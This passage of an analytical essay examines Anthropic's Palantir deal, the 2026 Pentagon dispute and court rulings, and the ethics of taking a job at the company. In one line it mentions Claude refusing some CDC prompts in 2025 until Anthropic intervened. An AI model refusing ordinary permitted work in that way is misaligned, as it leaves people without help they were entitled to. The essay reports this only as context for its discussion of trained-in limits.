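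The two courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws, though neither relied on a hidden off switch. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system, and the district court found no reason to think Anthropic would. It also found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it. The appeals court applied a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that this law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding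 that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Judge Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" implies deception because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", so it doesn't cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. The disagreement matters for any lab that wants its limits to work, because a limit trained into a model, unlike a usage policy, works without anyone monitoring how the model is used. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to resolve the problem. The majority treated this kind of influence over a model as part of the security risk, so if its ruling stands, the Pentagon could exclude a lab for the only sort of limit that the lab can enforce.

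### Whether a refusal would have changed anything

In early 2026 the Pentagon depended heavily on Claude. Axios reported that it was the only model available on the military's classified systems. A senior official conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Anthropic's complaint quotes another official as saying of the company, "we need them and we need them now". Even Trump's ban gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

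This is hard to reconcile with Palantir's earlier partnership with Microsoft to offer GPT-4 in classified environments. Perhaps that service never reached the systems in question, or Axios' sources were imprecise. If Claude really had no rival on classified systems for more than a year, a refusal by Anthropic in 2024 might have delayed the military's use of advanced models on secret data by about as long. But the lack of a rival may have been partly a result of the deal, because agencies that already had Claude had less reason to rush another lab's model through accreditation.

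Events after the break suggest that Anthropic was replaceable. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, and the military later moved to models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. It is less clear how quickly the military switched. Michael said Maven had moved to other models months earlier, while the BBC's sources said it still included Claude in late September. Both may be partly right if most users had moved and some had not. If the BBC's sources were right, the Pentagon missed its own deadline, since in early March it had given its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

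On either account, the replacement took months. But that was in 2026, when several labs had strong models and wanted the work. The Pentagon would have had fewer good candidates in 2024, although starting with a different model is probably easier than replacing one that staff already use. If Anthropic had refused the deal, the most likely result would therefore have been some delay, after which the Pentagon would have used another lab's model on terms no stricter than Anthropic's.

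The break also tests the hope that supplying the government would give Anthropic influence over it. Anthropic was in a stronger position than most suppliers. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he delivered his ultimatum, and to Amodei's knowledge the two limits had never held back the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon still would not accept them. Demand for its technology did preserve some of Anthropic's dealings with the government. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, according to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

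Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised its concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had stayed out in 2024, the Pentagon might have got every supplier to agree to "all lawful uses" with little public argument. The dispute made many more people aware that the government can lawfully buy Americans' personal records and that AI makes those records far more revealing. This public awareness was a benefit of the deal, but Hubinger did not give it as a reason for the deal in 2024, and it did not stop the Pentagon from turning to other labs.

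## What the deal meant for people considering a job at Anthropic

Someone with a job offer from Anthropic in November 2024 could turn it down because of the Palantir deal. She had reason to ask how much her work would help the military and whether Anthropic would keep to its published limits on Claude's use. She also had to consider whether managers told staff the truth, and whether Anthropic's pay and culture would make it hard for her to judge the company fairly.

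### Which jobs serve the military

The LessWrong commenter who warned of "the blood of millions" was addressing anyone "in any way involved in this project". That could mean only the people who prepared Claude for Palantir's customers, or it could include researchers who worked on Claude's general abilities, because Anthropic was supplying its existing models. A researcher who had made those models better at reading long documents had also made them better at reading intercepts, whether or not she had heard of Palantir.

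Semafor's *Anthropic's popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) cites an estimate by the writer Scott Alexander that defense contracts made up perhaps 5% of Anthropic's business. Revenue is a poor measure of harm, though, because even a small contract can cover the most lethal uses.

The best-known career advice on such jobs comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose work with a large social impact. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), its guide to the question, concludes that "it's complicated". The guide recommends considering jobs in safety research, security and some kinds of governance, which can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. Most other jobs, from training more powerful models to sales and communications, mainly help the company succeed. The guide advises against those unless the candidate trusts the company's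 leaders enough to feel "awesome" about the company being a force for good.

80,000 Hours last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, three months before the deal. The guide covers catastrophic risk but doesn't mention military work, and its distinction between roles only partly applies there. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying Claude does little to help a targeting officer, but a safety researcher who makes Claude follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful to every customer, including that officer. The researcher's work may also prevent deaths if a more reliable model makes up fewer meetings when it summarizes intercepted communications.

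80,000 Hours rejects the argument, which candidates sometimes make, that someone else would take the job if they refused. Employers usually offer a job to the person they expect to do it best, and good candidates are scarce. If the work is harmful, doing it well makes matters worse. This reasoning is persuasive for senior researchers, but one engineer's absence would have made almost no difference to what the Pentagon received. A candidate who objects to military work has a stronger argument if she says she does not want to take part in it, because that reason does not depend on what anyone else does.

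### Promises and candour

Anthropic broke no public promise by signing with Palantir, since it had announced the exceptions in June. The critics who distrust the company most object to other things. One EA Forum post collects evidence that Dario Amodei gave early investors the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account pushed that frontier. The post also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy and lobbying against strong regulation, and advises staff to treat it as a normal lab in a race.

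In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left a large philanthropic funder to help design Claude's character, and he took up some of the same charges in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought that breaking a commitment not to push the frontier would be bad, but noted that Anthropic had at times made real sacrifices to hold back. In his view, a company that sincerely meant to hold back and later changed course has not necessarily broken a promise. That distinction is fair, but a candidate still cannot count on the policy she read before joining.

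Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has told candidates not to rely on such policies. In an October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he called it unwise for AI companies to make ironclad promises in a field that changes so fast. He would instead show a recruit about 20 things Anthropic had done more responsibly than its competitors and ask her to judge the whole record. But 19 good decisions can always outweigh one bad one, so this approach gives an employee no clear point at which to leave. The EA Forum post suggests writing down in advance what evidence would make her quit.

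The best testimony about Anthropic's candour over the deal comes from Hubinger, who wrote that the company had been "extremely forthright about this internally" and that the announcement did not surprise him. His colleague who checked the terms evidently got an answer. Neither account shows that ordinary staff saw the contract or covers the later loosening of the terms. Even completely honest managers could leave staff uninformed about how agencies used Claude, because Anthropic could not see this itself.

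*Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei often thought aloud to employees on Slack and trusted them to keep it private. This became harder to sustain as the company grew. During the Pentagon dispute, he sent more than 2,000 employees a 1,600-word memo that called OpenAI's rival deal "safety theater". The Decoder reported that The Information, a technology news site, had published the memo. If Amodei expects more leaks, he has a reason to tell staff less.

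Employees' freedom to disagree in public is harder to assess. Anthropic once used non-disparagement agreements that barred some departing staff from criticising it or disclosing the agreements. It has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. Carlsmith negotiated his own terms before he joined. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish about his work there, but may write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A well-known writer can probably get such terms more easily than a junior engineer.

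### Pay and colleagues

80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", meaning pay so good, and so tied to staying, that people remain after they think they should leave. At Anthropic, this can affect even people who plan to give the money away. According to employees on evhub's page, staff who joined before about mid-2024 had a three-to-one donation match on up to half of their equity. Someone with $1 million in shares could pledge $500,000 to charity and have the company add $1.5 million. Later recruits got a one-to-one match, which would add $500,000. Under either match, an employee who wants no money for herself still has a charitable reason to hope that Anthropic's value rises, and so to think well of deals that raise it.

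Colleagues may influence employees as much as money does. One commenter in the same thread did not think joining was unethical, but argued that the environment influences people in ways that are hard to notice, even when they are trying to do what is right. 80,000 Hours adds that employees are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions", so a candidate who asks them about the Palantir deal will hear from a biased sample. It recommends keeping friends and savings outside the company and staying ready to quit. Carlsmith said he would manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave and see his equity lose value.

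The advisers have ties to Anthropic and to each other. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and co-founded the philanthropic organisation that is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours both disclose this. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but a candidate who hears similar advice from all of them should not count it as several independent opinions.

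### Whether to join anyway

Carlsmith supports joining Anthropic even though he thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology it and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be allowed to impose such a risk. He joined because he thought that he was well suited to the job and that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, for example by studying dangerous behaviour in leading models and publishing the results. He added that someone can do good work inside an organisation that is harmful overall.

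One reader replied that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the company from outside, for instance by working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith supports such restraint, and he argued that a leading lab can promote it by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation. That depends on the lab being willing to do so when it is expensive, and Carlsmith was wary of plans that require Anthropic to accept crippling commercial losses. Anthropic showed that it would accept a substantial loss for a principle when it refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but the contracts were worth only about 5% of its business, so losing them would not be crippling.

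Another EA Forum author, asked by several software engineers whether to work at a leading lab, always answers "No", arguing that the labs' main product is research that brings superhuman machines closer and that no lab is on track to make those machines safe. Karnofsky responds to this kind of argument that too many of Anthropic's competitors do not want to slow down and would welcome its departure. The disagreement is about how much difference one more strong competitor makes to the race, and the Palantir deal is barely relevant to that question.

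The deal matters more to a third EA Forum critic, who complained that Anthropic had shifted towards "commercialising models for Amazon and the military" while 80,000 Hours kept recommending it to engineers. The critic holds that safety starts with protecting people alive today, so a company whose product helps to kill some of them is already failing at safety. Most of the critic's case, though, concerns the founders' earlier work at OpenAI, where they rapidly scaled up the models that led to ChatGPT. The critic concedes that people who joined Anthropic later are probably not responsible for that work, but asks them whether they are comfortable following those leaders.

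Supporters gave the deal even less weight. Carlsmith leaves it out of his list of Anthropic's controversies within the AI safety community, and for Karnofsky it could be at most one item in a long record. That seems like too little weight by the standard of 80,000 Hours, which tells candidates to judge a company by costly actions such as "corporate deals" rather than by its statements. The deal was good evidence that Anthropic would work with the military and accept a partner with very different principles, but little evidence of whether its safety research was any good.

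### Who joined, left or protested

Nobody appears to have said publicly that the 2024 deal made them join Anthropic, turn it down or leave. People rarely announce that they declined a job, so a few may have quietly done so because of the deal, but it did not visibly hurt recruitment. Seven months later, Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one. These figures do not show why people moved, and the deal could have put off some applicants without reversing the trend.

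The 2026 dispute produced far more open protest, mostly at Anthropic's rivals. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter (Fortune, 2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that the letter urged both companies to refuse the Pentagon the same two uses Anthropic had refused. In March, 37 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the court to side with Anthropic. They included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean (Fortune, 2026).

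At least two senior people left OpenAI soon after it signed its own Pentagon deal. *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage* (Low, 2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, covers both departures. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware in the robotics division, resigned explicitly over the contract and said that lethal autonomy and surveillance without judicial oversight had "deserved more deliberation". Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, joined Anthropic. His move is weaker evidence of the dispute's effect, because he praised Anthropic's talent and research taste as well as its values, and wanted to return to hands-on research.

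There were fewer visible signs of discontent inside Anthropic. A single source told Axios of "internal disquiet" among its engineers about working with the Pentagon. The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left in February 2026, but the Journal linked his departure partly to a change in a long-held safety policy, not to military work. Amodei said that Anthropic had lost only two people to Meta's huge pay offers in 2025, compared with "several dozen" from OpenAI. He had a strong incentive to publicize this, and it shows loyalty to Anthropic in general, not approval of its government contracts.

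The dispute improved Anthropic's standing with applicants, at least for a while. The investor Roy Bahat said in The Washington Post's *Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon made Claude hugely popular* that "this month, Anthropic wins the vibe check with talent", and the Journal called the advantage "momentary". Some of the admiration may have rested on a misunderstanding. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon's Claude Use in Iran Is a Reminder* pointed out that Anthropic had never objected to military use as such. Anthropic was therefore the wrong choice for anyone who joined in March 2026 to get away from military work.

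### One researcher's decision

Suppose in December 2024 Anthropic offers a job to a researcher who studies what happens inside AI models. She accepts that governments analyse intelligence, but she will not help anyone choose whom to bomb.

The public terms allow the work she accepts, but they leave targeting a grey area, and Anthropic can loosen them by contract. The choice of partner should worry her more. Palantir had worked on Project Maven and, as Albergotti later put it, declines on principle to control how the US government uses its technology. She could therefore ask, before signing:

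- Does any contract let an agency use Claude to find, rank or recommend targets, in AIP or in another Palantir product?
- If Anthropic widens the exceptions, will staff hear about it beforehand?
- What can Anthropic see of the way agencies use Claude on classified systems?
- May I refuse government projects, and may I criticise them publicly after I leave?

A candidate for a research job who asked about the contracts might not get a full answer. Judging by what Anthropic later told the courts, an honest answer about classified systems would have been that the company could see almost nothing inside them. She could then reasonably take the research job and refuse any role adapting Claude for the government. She should also write down that she will leave if Anthropic lets Claude help select targets, and tell a friend outside the company about that commitment.

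Claude's reported use in the Maduro raid would not have settled the question for her, because nobody has established what it did there. Amodei's statement in February 2026 that the Pentagon used Claude for operational planning would have been a serious warning. The attack on Iran met her condition. According to Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*, US forces were extensively using the Maven Smart System, which included Claude. Neither of Anthropic's two remaining limits covered what she objected to.

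If she had known all this in 2024 and her condition was never to work for a company that helps with targeting, she should have declined. If she objected only to doing such work herself, she could still have taken the job, though her research might make Claude more useful to the people choosing targets. If she hadn't known, she would have had to decide whether to stay in March 2026, when outsiders were chalking their thanks on the pavement outside her office. By then Anthropic would have been paying her for more than a year, and she would probably have liked her colleagues.
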